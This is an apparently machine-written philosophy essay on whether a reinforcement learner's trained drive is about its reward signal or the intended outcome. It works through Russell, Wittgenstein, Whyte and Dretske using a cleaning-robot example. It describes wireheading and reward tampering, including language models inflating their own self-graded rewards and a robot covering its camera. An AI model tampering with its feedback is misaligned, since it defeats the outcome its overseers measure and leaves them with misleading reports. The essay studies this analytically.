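# Success semantics, desire satisfaction and wireheading: is a trained drive about its reward signal?

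## A cleaning robot, its reward signal and what it might want

In the philosophy of mind, success semantics is the theory that a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it would fulfil the agent's desires. Frank Ramsey suggested the theory and J. T. Whyte developed it. For example, someone who wants milk and believes there is milk in the fridge will walk to the fridge. The walk succeeds exactly when there is milk there, so that is what the belief is about. Because the theory explains beliefs in terms of desires, it also needs an account of what desires are about. One old answer is that a desire is for whatever ends it, so hunger is for food because food ends hunger.

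The answer has an awkward consequence for machines that learn from rewards. Such a machine receives a number as feedback, which stands in for some result its designers care about. If the number alone can switch off a trained drive as completely as the real result does, the drive seems to have been about the number all along. If that conclusion (the "signal verdict") is right, a machine that tampers with its own feedback is getting what it wants.

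### Content, fulfilment and quieting

The content of a desire is the state of affairs that it is a desire for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Desire* (2009) uses a cup of tea to explain why most theories speak of states of affairs rather than objects. Suppose Nora wants tea. If her desire is to drink a cup soon, it would not be satisfied by possessing a cup without drinking it, or by drinking one years from now. "Tea" is shorthand, and giving the content of her desire means saying which situation would satisfy it. The article also compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands, because a true belief fits the world as it is, while a desire calls for the world to change. A desire can therefore have a content that never comes about, and a theorist has to explain what would satisfy the desire even if nothing ever does.

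People use "satisfied" to mean either that a desire is fulfilled or that a drive is quieted. A desire is fulfilled when the desired state comes about, whether or not the agent notices or feels anything. A drive is an internal state that keeps behaviour going until something stops it, and it is quieted when it no longer influences behaviour, whatever the cause.

Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, separates a desire that has a true content from a desire that terminates normally, and two of Shaw's examples pull fulfilment and quieting apart. A person with an insatiable desire to eat is eating, so the desire has what it is for, and yet it does not go away. A person who swallows a desire-erasing pill stops wanting to eat without having eaten anything. Shaw would not call the pill satisfaction in any sense, because normal termination has to run through food and the bodily mechanisms that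 make people feel they have had enough. Quieting is the broader notion, and the pill counts. (Theories about what desires are for should also be kept apart from the theories of welfare that bear the name "desire satisfaction", on which a person's life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true.)

### Reward signals and wireheading

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a single number, the reward signal, after each step it takes. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour which led to high reward becomes more likely. The designers choose the number to track an outcome. For example, a chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Textbooks describe the agent's goal as collecting as much reward as possible over the long run. This accurately describes what the algorithm optimises, but it leaves open whether the trained agent contains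 any state that is *about* reward. A sensor or a set of transistors computes the reward, often inside the machine's own casing, although the theory treats that hardware as part of the agent's environment.

Wireheading is producing the reward signal directly, without the outcome that the designers meant it to track. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalize the idea in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Let *u*(*s*) be the true value of a state of the world *s*. The agent never sees this value, only an observed reward *r* = *d*(*u*(*s*)), where the function *d* describes how the value is changed, if at all, before it reaches the agent. If the sensor is accurate, *d* returns the value unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report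 1, *d* returns 1 for every input, and *r* no longer carries any information about the world.

Something close to this is easy to produce in small language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had a model write one-sentence news summaries and used its own grades as its reward. Reward climbed to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an outside score instead, reward and quality were both about 0.20. Part of the gap was overconfidence, since a model whose self-grades had no effect on its reward still graded itself about 0.55 too high on the same task, compared with 0.92 when its self-grades set the reward.

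### The robot, four cases and two designs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and might simply close its eyes. To ask what a trained drive is about, suppose this robot has a dirt sensor, consisting of a camera and a program that reports either "clean" or "dirty". During training, the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the sensor reads clean and 0 otherwise. Training leaves it with a drive to clean, which is on while the floor counts as dirty and makes the robot sweep. Once the floor counts as clean, the drive turns off and the robot parks itself.

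Four cases test what this drive is about.

1. The plain case: the floor is clean and the sensor reads clean.
2. The covered camera: the floor is dirty, but a cloth hangs over the lens, and the sensor reads clean because it finds no dirt in a black picture.
3. The broken sensor: the floor is clean, but a fault makes the sensor read dirty.
4. The power cut: someone switches the robot off, and there is no reading at all.

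If the robot hung up the cloth itself, the covered camera is a case of wireheading, though writers define the term differently. Amodei and colleagues class a robot's closing its eyes as a problem of imperfect observation, and reserve "wireheading" for an agent that tampers with the physical device computing its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and colleagues, 2019) likewise connects the term with tampering with the reward program or its output. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) includes agents that corrupt their own observations. These differences matter little to the question of content, because under every definition the robot gets the signal without the floor being clean.

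An engineer could implement "counts as dirty" in two ways. In the signal-quieted robot, the sensor reading alone controls the drive, so "clean" turns it off and "dirty" turns it on. The belief-quieted robot estimates the state of the floor, and its drive turns off only when it judges the floor clean. It treats the reading as evidence, along with anything else it can detect, such as how much dust the brush is collecting or whether a cloth covers the lens. Both robots received the same rewards in training. As long as nobody covers or breaks the sensor, they can behave exactly alike, so a record of ordinary working days would not be enough to identify which one was sweeping the office.

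| Case | Floor | Reading | Signal-quieted drive | Belief-quieted drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case | clean | clean | off | off |
| Covered camera | dirty | clean | off | on if the robot knows about the cloth, otherwise off |
| Broken sensor | clean | dirty | on | off if other evidence outweighs the reading, otherwise on |
| Power cut | either | none | off | off |

The list includes the power cut because, like the pill, it quiets any drive. It can also quiet a drive before the drive is fulfilled. Suppose a caretaker mops the floor an hour after the robot has lost power. If the drive was for a clean floor, it is now fulfilled, but too late for the clean floor to have ended it. Shaw discusses a man, Tom, who loses his appetite and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. What Tom had wanted to happen does happen, but eating did not end his desire, which had already gone.

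A signal-quieted design is not hard to build. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three "needs". Each need starts at 0.5 and grows with time, and certain events relieve it: seeing something new, picking up an object, opening a door. The total drive *D* is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward for relief is the amount by which *D* has just fallen. Over an episode, these rewards add up to *D* at the start minus *D* at the end, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 from relief. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that resets all the needs to zero. When the task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents with the reset learned to solve it in 2 of 80 runs, and agents without the reset in 71 of 80.

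Those numbers call for caution, because the agents with the reset did poorly even by the standard of their own reward. On every layout that Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more than 0.75, and the best strategies found used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal. The agents with the reset mostly failed to learn anything, and their behaviour stayed close to random. The experiment shows that a drive can be built with an off-switch that a signal can reach, and that such a drive can wreck learning. Because Metoyer wrote the needs in by hand, it does not show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a switch by itself.

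The closest parallel to the belief-quieted robot in the literature is a comparison of two cleaning agents by Majha and colleagues. One agent loses reward whenever it sees disorder, and the other's reward depends on its model of the world. The first can avoid losing reward by closing its eyes, but this doesn't help the second, because an agent that updates its beliefs sensibly will not conclude from a dark picture that the dirt has gone. The second agent could still cheat by overwriting the belief stored in its memory, or by replacing the routine that forms beliefs with one that always returns the most rewarding answer. The parallel is imperfect, since the belief-quieted robot's reward came from the sensor and only its off-switch depends on belief. In that respect the robot is closer to the view in *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx 2026), which takes reward signals to be evidence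 about what a mind is after. But the robot has the same loophole as the second agent, since anyone who can write "the floor is clean" straight into its memory can quiet its drive while the floor is still filthy.

### The argument in steps

With the cases in place, the reasoning behind the signal verdict takes three premises:

1. A drive is about what would quiet it.
2. The signal without the outcome quiets the drive as fully as the signal and the outcome together.
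3. The outcome without the signal does not quiet the drive.

Therefore the drive is about the signal, and not about the outcome.

Step 1 is the philosophical premise. It is roughly the view in *The Analysis of Mind* (Russell, 1921), which defines the purpose of a stretch of animal behaviour as the result that ends it. Shaw warns against assuming this premise, because what ends a desire need not be what the desire was for. The power cut shows that step 1 needs some restriction, since otherwise every drive in every machine would be partly about being switched off. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about how a particular machine works, and anyone with access to the machine could test them. Both are true by construction for the signal-quieted robot. Covering its camera turns its drive off as completely as a clean floor with a clean reading does, and the broken sensor keeps it sweeping a spotless floor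 until the battery runs down.

The argument needs step 3 to rule out the content "the outcome or the signal", though people who put it informally often stop after step 2. The drive is off when the floor is clean and the sensor reads clean, and also when a covered camera makes the sensor read clean over a dirty floor. It is on when the floor is dirty and the sensor reads dirty. Step 2 doesn't settle the remaining case, in which a broken sensor reads dirty over a clean floor. If the drive stays on in that case, it goes off exactly when the sensor reads clean, and step 1 gives the content "the sensor reads clean". If it goes off in that case too, step 1 gives the content "the floor is clean or the sensor reads clean".

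Adding a second switch to the signal-quieted robot gives it that either-or profile. The switch turns the drive off once the brush has picked up no dust for ten minutes. When the sensor breaks, this robot sweeps the clean floor for ten minutes and then stops, so step 3 is false of it. (A clean floor has to affect the robot somehow to quiet its drive, so "the outcome without the signal" can only mean the outcome acting through some channel other than the reward signal, in this case the brush reading.) Even on the weaker conclusion, that the drive is for a clean floor *or* a clean reading, a robot that covers its own camera still gets what its drive is for. Step 3 adds that a clean floor by itself does not satisfy the drive.

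This form of the argument fails for the belief-quieted robot, at least when the robot is well informed. If it knows about the cloth, the clean reading does not quiet its drive, so step 2 is false. If the empty brush persuades it that the sensor has failed, the clean floor quiets the drive without the signal, so step 3 is false too. A defender of the signal verdict can reply by replacing the signal in the argument with the robot's judgement that the floor is clean. That judgement quiets the drive even when the floor is dirty, as when somebody covers the lens and the robot does not notice, and a clean floor does not quiet the drive without the judgement. By step 1, the drive would then be about the judgement. But a person who wants a clean floor also stops mopping on coming to believe that the floor is clean, and keeps mopping while in doubt. If the reasoning works for the robot, it also works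 for the person, and hardly anyone would accept that the person wants a belief rather than a clean floor.

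## Content as whatever quiets the drive

The premise that a drive is about whatever would quiet it comes from the third lecture of *The Analysis of Mind*, in which Russell tries to replace what he takes to be the ordinary view of desire. On that view, someone who hopes for rain and someone who expects rain both have an image of rain in mind and differ only in their attitude to it. The imagined rain comes first, and any discomfort or action follows from wanting it. Russell reverses the order, so that discomfort comes first and makes the creature move, and the object of its desire is whatever result ends the movement.

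### Russell's behaviour-cycle

Russell calls a sensation uncomfortable if it causes movements that tend to end it, and pleasant if it causes no movement or only movement that prolongs it. A hungry animal grows restless, sniffs about, goes where it has often found food, eats, and lies down. Russell calls such a series a behaviour-cycle. Its movements tend to cause a certain result and continue until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts them. Russell defines "purpose" and "desire" solely in terms of this cycle. The purpose is the result that ends the cycle, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal desires that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts.

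These definitions don't require an animal to picture what it is after. A bird that builds its first nest, lays eggs, sits on them and feeds the chicks cannot have foreseen the result. An impulse prompts each step, and together the steps happen to produce that result. Yet people can usually tell whether a familiar animal is hungry or frightened, and they have only its actions to go by. Russell infers that an animal's desire is only a pattern in its behavior, and he thinks the same explanation will work for people.

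Russell draws his evidence about humans from psychoanalysis. A patient claims to pursue one end but acts in ways likely to bring about a different one, and the analyst trusts the actions over the patient's word. In Russell's example, people have an impulse to hurt those they hate, so they come to believe that these people are wicked and that punishment will reform them. He thinks the criminal law would have been milder if reform had really been the motive.

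Russell allows that people can know what they want. A desire is "conscious" when it comes with a true belief about what will bring quiet, and "unconscious" otherwise. Only experience shows what ends a discomfort, so mistakes are common, and a mistake can produce a new desire. For example, a jilted lover wants revenge but is too proud to admit it, and decides that he needs to travel round the world. The wish to travel is real, because it moves him, but he finds the East disappointing. Then he hears that the woman has been jilted too, and the tropical islands suddenly delight him. On Russell's theory, what finally settles him shows what he wanted all along. But hearing the news is what settles him, and it would have done so even if the news were false.

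This evidence supports the theory less than Russell hoped. Najjar, in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, points out that defenders of the ordinary view could also explain these facts, and doubts that common sense ever held all desires to be conscious. Russell concedes that the facts do not logically refute the ordinary view. Najjar suspects that Russell's real objection was philosophical, and that he disliked the idea of a mental state that is by nature directed at an object.

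### The four cases on Russell's theory

In the plain case, the floor and the reading are both clean when the signal-quieted robot stops sweeping, so the case can't show which was the purpose. By Russell's definition, the robot with the covered camera has reached the purpose of its cycle, and the broken sensor case shows that this purpose is not a clean floor. So far, the theory implies that the drive is about its signal. But a power cut also stops the sweeping, so unless something rules out that ending, the theory implies that the robot also wanted to be switched off.

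Russell's list of interruptions ought to rule out a power cut as something the robot desires. The robot can start again in the morning, so the power cut is not quite death and would have to count as an accident. Russell defines an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws causing mechanical movements. He has in mind an animal that falls off a cliff, struggles in the air and then lies still, though nobody would say it desired the ground. But all of the robot's sweeping is mechanical movement under physical laws, so if the power cut is an accident, so is everything else the robot does.

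(Russell also restricts behaviour-cycles to movements that depend on the special properties of nervous tissue, which would keep robots out of the theory altogether. Yet he admits that people might stop attributing desires to animals if physics and chemistry could account for what animals do. The restriction therefore looks more like a report of where people now apply the word than a reason for applying it there.)

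Russell's lecture describes a human case similar to the covered camera. People want the whole world to admire them, cannot bring this about, and get much of the satisfaction by believing that it does. Russell calls this a desire for a belief, and says that satisfying it never completely ends the original discomfort. Because some restlessness remains, he can say that the vain man wanted admiration and not just the belief. The same test counts against saying that the robot wanted a clean floor, since the cloth turns its drive off completely. It would also count against saying that a vain man wanted admiration if his self-deception worked perfectly.

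### The punch and the coal cellar

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that, on this kind of theory, if someone wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away their appetite, then the punch was what they wanted. He does not name his target in that passage, but Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, has little doubt that it was Russell. Like the power cut in the robot example, the punch ends the behaviour without supplying anything that the behaviour was for.

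The example rests on Wittgenstein's view that a desire is connected internally with its object. The wish itself determines what would fulfil it, much as the sentence "it is raining" determines what weather would make it true. Whether an apple would also end the feeling of hunger is a separate question that only experience can answer. A person can sensibly say that they wished for an apple but were satisfied by a pear. On Russell's definitions this makes no sense, because whatever satisfied them was what they had wished for.

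This blocks the step from "the signal quiets the drive" to "the drive is about the signal", but it doesn't explain what the drive is about instead. Baumann observes in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* that Wittgenstein gives no account of his own of how a desire gets its content. The gap is easy to overlook with people, since they can say what they want. For a cleaning robot that can't tell us, saying that the content is internal to the drive doesn't help us decide whether the drive is about the floor or the reading.

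Griffin found that Russell had already used an objection like the punch himself, in *Theory of Knowledge*, written eight years before *The Analysis of Mind*. Russell used it against William James, who had proposed that a person's idea of his dog counts as knowledge if it leads, through a chain of experiences, to perceptions of a jumping, barking, hairy body. Russell imagined wanting to be with his dog and setting off for the next street to look for it. On the way he falls into a coal cellar, where the dog has also fallen. His idea has led him to the dog, but he did not know where the dog was. To exclude such cases, James would have to distinguish the results a person intends from those that merely happen, which would require a theory of desire.

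Griffin turns the case against Russell's own theory by supposing that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends Russell's search, so his theory implies that he wanted to fall into a coal cellar. Griffin adds that not even a psychoanalyst would say this. An analyst who thought the fall was no accident would look for some further aim, such as escaping a stressful appointment later that day, and Russell's theory has no way to identify that aim.

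Griffin's best guess is that Russell thought his list of interruptions protected him, but Griffin argues that it does not. Death is clear enough to exclude, but accidents are not. When a bottle slips from someone's hand and smashes, an observer who doesn't know what the person wanted cannot tell whether a desire for a drink was frustrated or a desire to drop the bottle was satisfied. Russell had remarked that animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it. Griffin answers that a stunned animal may get up and fall several times, while a mountaineer who wants to be first up a peak can succeed only once.

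Interruption by another behaviour-cycle is harder still. A man goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple. To an observer, he looks exactly like a man who wanted an apple. The observer can say that one cycle interrupted another only by already knowing that the man wanted a banana, and Russell's theory was supposed to supply that knowledge. The same difficulty arises if a draught blows the cloth over the robot's lens. We can't say whether this interrupted the drive or satisfied it without already knowing whether the drive is for a clean floor or a clean reading.

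### What usually ends the cycle

A natural repair is to define a desire's object as what tends to end behaviour of that kind, rather than what ended it this time. Russell's wording partly suggests this, since he describes movements "tending" to cause a result when he defines a behaviour-cycle, though not when he defines purpose. Searches for apples rarely end with a punch, so the punch no longer counts as the object of the desire.

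Griffin's main objection is that nobody can work out the tendency without first choosing a reference class, the set of cases to count. This problem arises throughout statistics. The chance that a search for apples succeeds, for example, depends on whether one counts searches in orchards or searches during famines. But statisticians can at least start with searches for apples. On Russell's theory, one can't call a piece of behaviour a search for apples until one knows how it tends to end, and one can't work out how it tends to end until one knows which other pieces of behaviour belong with it.

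The robot mostly avoids this circle. An engineer can identify the drive as an internal state that is either on or off, and can count every run during which it was on without first deciding what it is for. Suppose a log shows 100 runs. In 92 of them, the floor became clean, the sensor read clean and the robot stopped. In 4, the floor became clean but a faulty sensor kept the robot sweeping until someone repaired it. In 3, a cloth covered the lens while the floor was dirty, and in 1, the power failed before the floor was clean. These figures give two different measures of what "tends to end" the sweeping.

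| Candidate | Share of endings at which it was present | How often the sweeping stopped as soon as it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 96 of 100 | 92 of 96 |
| Clean reading | 99 of 100 | 99 of 99 |
| Power cut | 1 of 100 | 1 of 1 |

The left-hand measure, which is based on what such runs usually end with, rules out the power cut because power cuts are rare. The right-hand measure does not, because a power cut always stops the robot. Griffin makes the same point about the original examples in a footnote: few searches for a dog end in a coal cellar, but falling into a coal cellar does tend to end a search. The repair therefore has to use the left-hand measure.

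Even then, the clean reading comes out slightly ahead of the clean floor. The repair excludes the punch because it was rare, but the reading was present at the end of nearly every run. The repair therefore saves Russell's theory from Wittgenstein's example, but the theory still implies that the drive is about its signal. The margin also depends on which runs the engineer includes in the log. Without the days with cloths and faults, the floor and the reading tie at 92 out of 92. If the robot has learned to hang up the cloth, the reading is far ahead. This is the reference class problem again, since what the drive is about now depends on which days are counted.

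The statistical theory has a different problem with agents that usually fail. Griffin imagines a police force that seldom catches anyone. Its efforts tend to end with the criminals getting away, so on the statistical theory it wants them to escape. Selecting the cases carefully might give the right answer for the police, but not for the people who looked for the elixir of life, since none of them ever found it. Similarly, if a cleaning robot had a worn-out battery and most of its runs ended with the battery flat and the floor half swept, the theory would make a flat battery the object of its drive.

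Shaw's idea of normal termination avoids this result because what counts as normal depends on biological function, not frequency. A robot's drive could then be for a clean floor even if the robot rarely managed to clean one. But this requires a theory of what a mechanism is for. A theory based on a history of selection or training must still specify which link in the causal chain the mechanism was selected or trained to bring about.

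### Fulfilment, relief and self-knowledge

Baumann tries to keep part of both philosophers' views, and begins by distinguishing two ways a desire can end. It is satisfied, in Baumann's sense, when it ends with pleasure or relief from discomfort. It may also simply cease, as when someone gives up hope of getting spaghetti carbonara today and the wish fades. Neither is the same as fulfilment, which is getting what one wanted. Annie's desire for a ham sandwich is fulfilled but not satisfied if she eats one and is still hungry. She might also get a cheese sandwich instead and find that it satisfies her better than ham would have.

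Baumann adds that the relief must result from the agent's own behaviour, and that the discomfort must have caused that behaviour, so the punch doesn't count as satisfaction. These conditions also exclude the case where a stranger secretly puts a happiness-inducing substance in someone's coffee. For the robot, they exclude the cases where a caretaker pulls the plug or a draught blows the cloth over the lens.

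It does not exclude wireheading, though. Baumann grants that it would be "a different story" if the coffee drinker had pulled unhappy faces to get a companion to add the substance. A robot that hangs a cloth over its own lens is much like the person pulling faces, since its drive caused the behaviour and the behaviour ended the drive. A robot that pressed its own off-switch would pass too, unless the requirement of relief disqualifies it. But it is hard to say what relief would be in this robot other than the drive turning off.

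The condition also admits some accidents. Baumann borrows a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber wants to kill his companion, and the thought makes him so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope. The desire caused the movement and the movement caused the death, but he did not drop his companion on purpose. Likewise, the robot's brush might knock over a coat stand so that a coat lands on the lens. Baumann doubts that a behaviourist can distinguish such accidents from purposeful acts without mentioning what the agent meant to do.

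Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein that what quiets a desire does not determine what the desire is for, but he keeps part of Russell's view of self-knowledge. Russell thought that people discover their own motives as they discover other people's, by watching what they do and inferring the desire behind it. Baumann defends a weaker claim. "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" sounds paradoxical, although an apple could fail to satisfy someone who wanted one. He concludes that a rational person who believes that they have a desire will also believe that fulfilling it would be satisfying. Someone who became convinced that it would not be satisfying at all ought to give up the wish.

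Suppose the signal-quieted robot could describe itself and reported that it wanted a clean floor. Its engineers could show it records from when its sensor was broken and a spotless floor left its drive running at full strength. On Baumann's principle, the robot could not rationally keep believing both that it wanted a clean floor and that a clean floor would do nothing to satisfy it. Evidence about what quiets the drive would then affect what the robot should believe about itself, even though quieting does not determine what it wants.

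How strongly this counts against the robot's claim to want a clean floor depends on what "satisfying" means. A mother can rationally want her children to thrive after her death without expecting to feel any relief when they do. Baumann seems to allow for this, because he lets a person keep a wish whose fulfilment is "choice-worthy in any way", and something can be worth choosing even if it doesn't quiet a drive. If being choice-worthy is enough, the robot could accept everything in the engineers' records and still maintain that it wants a clean floor.

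### The slide inward

The punch ends hunger without going through the ordinary route by which apples end it. The verdict that the drive is about its signal faces a further difficulty within the ordinary route itself. Suppose a clean floor makes the robot's sensor read clean, the reading sends a pulse along a wire, the pulse flips a switch, and the switch turns the drive off. The argument for taking the reading as the drive's content was that the reading quiets the drive without a clean floor, whereas a clean floor does not quiet the drive without the reading.

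An engineer can turn the drive off by sending a pulse down the wire while the sensor reads dirty, or keep it on by cutting the wire while the sensor reads clean. By the reasoning that preferred the reading to the floor, the drive is then about the pulse and not the reading. But flipping the switch by hand turns the drive off without any pulse, so by the same reasoning the drive is about the switch and not the pulse.

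Let *L*₀ be the clean floor, *L*₁ the clean reading, *L*₂ the pulse, and so on up to *L*ₙ, the drive's being off. For each neighbouring pair, the inner link *L*ᵢ₊₁ quiets the drive without the outer link *L*ᵢ, but *L*ᵢ does not quiet it without *L*ᵢ₊₁. Anyone who uses this pattern to argue that a drive is about *L*₁ rather than *L*₀ needs a reason not to use it again. Without one, the argument can be repeated until it reaches *L*ₙ, and every drive is about its own ending. Hunger and thirst would then have the same kind of object and differ only in which of them was to stop, and anything that switched a drive off, such as a punch, a pill or a power cut, would fulfil it perfectly.

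Griffin comes close to this conclusion by a different argument. Death ends every behaviour-cycle and brings permanent quiet, so on Russell's theory one might conclude that it was "the constant desire of every living thing". Griffin allows Russell to avoid this result by treating death as an interruption. That exception does not block the steps that lead to the conclusion here, because none of them involves death.

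A defender of Russell can object to the last step, because Russell defines the purpose of a cycle as the result that *brings* it to an end, and the ending cannot bring itself about. The objection is fair, but it moves the purpose back only one link in the causal chain, to the switch, which still comes after the reading. Covering its own camera would then get a robot only something that normally leads to what it wants, and so would cleaning the floor.

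This is a problem for the signal verdict. If being closer to the quieting makes something a better candidate for what the drive is about, the pulse and the switch are better candidates than the reading. If closeness doesn't matter, the reading's advantage over the floor needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that the robot's reward depended on the reading, so the reading shaped its training in a way that a pulse sent down the wire by hand would not have. That is a sensible reason to stop at the reading, but it depends on what the signal did besides quieting the drive.

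The punch example refutes Russell's theory as a complete account of what desires are for. He could repeat his request that readers attach nothing to "desire" beyond his definition. But then "the robot desires a clean reading" would mean only that a clean reading stops the robot, which the engineer who wired it already knew. That would not support the idea that a robot which tampers with its camera is getting what it wants in any ordinary sense. Baumann considers restricting the theory to basic drives and finds this option uninteresting. It does not help either, since a punch can take away plain hunger as easily as a wish for an apple.

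A theory can still use quieting as one condition among several. The extra condition would have to exclude the punch and the off-switch without assuming in advance what the drive is for, and give a reason for stopping at one link in the chain. Griffin sees no way to do this without distinguishing intended from unintended results. But Russell's remark about the falling animal suggests testing whether the result makes the same behaviour more likely when the drive returns. Eating an apple can make a hungry person more inclined to look for apples next time, whereas being punched does not make anyone more inclined to look for a punch. Griffin's stunned animal and his mountaineer show that counting actual repetitions is a poor test, but they are less of a problem for this one.

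## Content as what quiets the drive and reinforces behaviour

Whyte's 1991 paper *The Normal Rewards of Success* proposed a theory of desire that accounts for the difference between the apple and the punch. He kept the idea that the object of a desire would end the desire, and added that ending it must also make the agent more inclined to repeat what worked.

Whyte needed such a theory because success semantics explains the contents of beliefs in terms of desires. The account would be circular if it also explained the contents of desires in terms of beliefs, for example by saying that a desire is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true. Whyte therefore started with some "basic" desires, whose contents he could state without mentioning beliefs, and used them to explain the rest.

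### Whyte's basic desires

On Whyte's account, a drive *D* is a basic desire for an outcome *O* if *O*, occurring while *D* is active, would stop *D* from influencing what the agent does, in a way that makes the agent more disposed to repeat what it just did when *D* returns. An outcome that does both gives reinforcing satisfaction. In Whyte's example, eating cherries ends a craving for them for a while, and someone who got the cherries from a market stall is more likely to try that stall when the craving returns.

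Whyte did not state his account formally, but Chandler does in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (2006). *G* is the satisfaction condition of a desire *D* if and only if (i) *D* causes some action *A*, *A* causes *G*, and *G* causes *D* to cease, and (ii) *D*'s ceasing raises the probability that *D* will cause *A* in the future. If someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and finds some, getting the chocolate is the only part of the trip that both ends the desire and makes them more likely to go to the fridge the next time they want chocolate.

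This handles the cases that were a problem for Russell's account. A glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, as Chandler points out, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. But sour milk does not encourage anyone to drink it again the next time they are hungry. The punch is ruled out for the same reason. If someone did seek another punch whenever the hunger returned, we would start to wonder whether they wanted a punch.

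It also matters that Whyte's condition concerns what an outcome *would* do, so he has no need to count how often it happens. Even for Griffin's unsuccessful police force, an arrest would end the hunt and make the police readier to use the same methods again, and an escape would not. Nor does it matter that nobody ever found the elixir of life, as long as finding it would have had the right effects. (Chandler's wording is less forgiving here if one takes it literally, since it requires an action that does cause *G*.)

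Pleasant substitutes are harder to exclude. In Wittgenstein's other example, someone wishes for an apple and is satisfied by a pear. The pear probably also makes them more likely to return to the same fruit bowl, so it meets both of Whyte's conditions. Whyte could answer that the basic desire was for fruit, and that the wish for an apple in particular came from something else. That may well be right about apples, but a cloth over the robot's lens is much more like the pear than like the punch, because it ends the drive and makes the robot more likely to do the same again.

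Whyte did not claim that all desires work this way. A desire to be cremated, or for one's distant descendants to prosper, is satisfied only after one's death, too late for its satisfaction to end the desire or reinforce any behaviour. Whyte therefore gave such desires their contents indirectly, through the beliefs they combine with, but Chandler thinks this cannot work.

### Dretske's rat

Fred Dretske connected desire with reinforcement in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, where the standard example is a rat in a conditioning box. Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) describes the process. At first, some state *C* inside the rat registers that a light is on, but *C* does not make the rat press the lever. The rat gets food only if it presses the lever while the light is on, which it eventually does by chance. After enough repetitions, *C* comes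 to cause the pressing movement *M*.

*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) explains what Dretske calls a pure desire. An animal has a pure desire for a stimulus *R* if an internal indicator tends to become linked to a movement when making that movement in the presence of the indicator results in *R*. The rat wants food because getting food causes these links to form.

Unlike Whyte's account, Dretske's does not require that a drive be quieted. A rat that kept pressing the lever forever without getting enough would still want food, so Shaw's insatiable eater is not a problem for Dretske. The drawback is that reinforcement alone does not tie a reward to one drive rather than another. If a rat is hungry and thirsty and gets water for pressing a lever, the water reinforces the pressing while both drives are active. Whyte can say that the water satisfied the thirst, because the hunger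 remains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dretske's view as stopping short of a complete theory of desire. He held that desires determine which states of affairs will drive learning from reward. Timothy Schroeder later went further and identified desires with the learning mechanism, so that to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. What the robot wants then depends on what its sensor reading represents. If "clean" represents the floor as clean, the robot learns from representations of a clean floor and so wants a clean floor, even on nights when a cloth makes the representation false. If the reading represents nothing beyond itself, the drive is for the reading. Deciding between these requires a theory of representation, which Schroeder's formula does not supply and Whyte was trying to provide.

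An observation Ludwig makes about Dretske's account suggests that the robot's drive is about the reading rather than the floor. The tendency to form links is a condition of the animal itself, and it can respond only to proximal stimuli, the ones that reach the animal's receptors. Certain stimuli will reinforce behaviour whatever more distant state of affairs produced them. Ludwig raises this as a difficulty for Dretske's theory of belief, but it is equally a difficulty for anyone who hopes that reinforcement will make the robot's drive about the floor, since the learning mechanism receives only a reading from the floor.

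Reinforcement may also be a poor model for people. Ludwig points out that a belief has no standard effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, hit you, or start planning your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want. Whether people repeat what worked also depends on their other beliefs and desires. A shopper who found cherries at the stall on Sunday, and knows that it closes on Mondays, will not go there on Monday however good the cherries were. Lockery and Stich similarly concluded that Dretske's account of representation fitted what neuroscientists then knew about conditioning but was a poor model of human thought. This limits what Whyte can do with his condition, though it matters less for a cleaning robot, which is much closer to the rat.

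### What the robot learns

A small calculation shows what reinforcement does to the signal-quieted robot, whose drive turns off whenever its sensor reads clean. Give each action a value *V*, and suppose that the higher an action's value, the more likely the robot is to choose it when the drive is on. Treat one evening's work as one step. At the end of the evening the robot receives a reward *r*, which is 1 if the sensor reads clean and 0 if it does not, and the training program updates the value of the action it took:

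*V*(new) = *V*(old) + 0.5 × (*r* − *V*(old))

The learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves the value halfway from where it was to the reward just received. All the values start at 0.

| What the robot does | Reward | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans, with a working sensor | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cleans again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Covers the camera | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Covers the camera again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
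| Cleans, with a broken sensor | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Presses its own off-switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row favours Whyte's condition. Baumann's requirement that the agent's own behaviour bring about the relief did not clearly rule out a robot that switched itself off. Whyte's condition does, because switching off quiets the drive but reinforces nothing. It also rules out a power cut in the middle of cleaning, which doesn't reinforce cleaning either. The value of cleaning falls if the program records the evening as a 0, and stays the same if the program loses power too.

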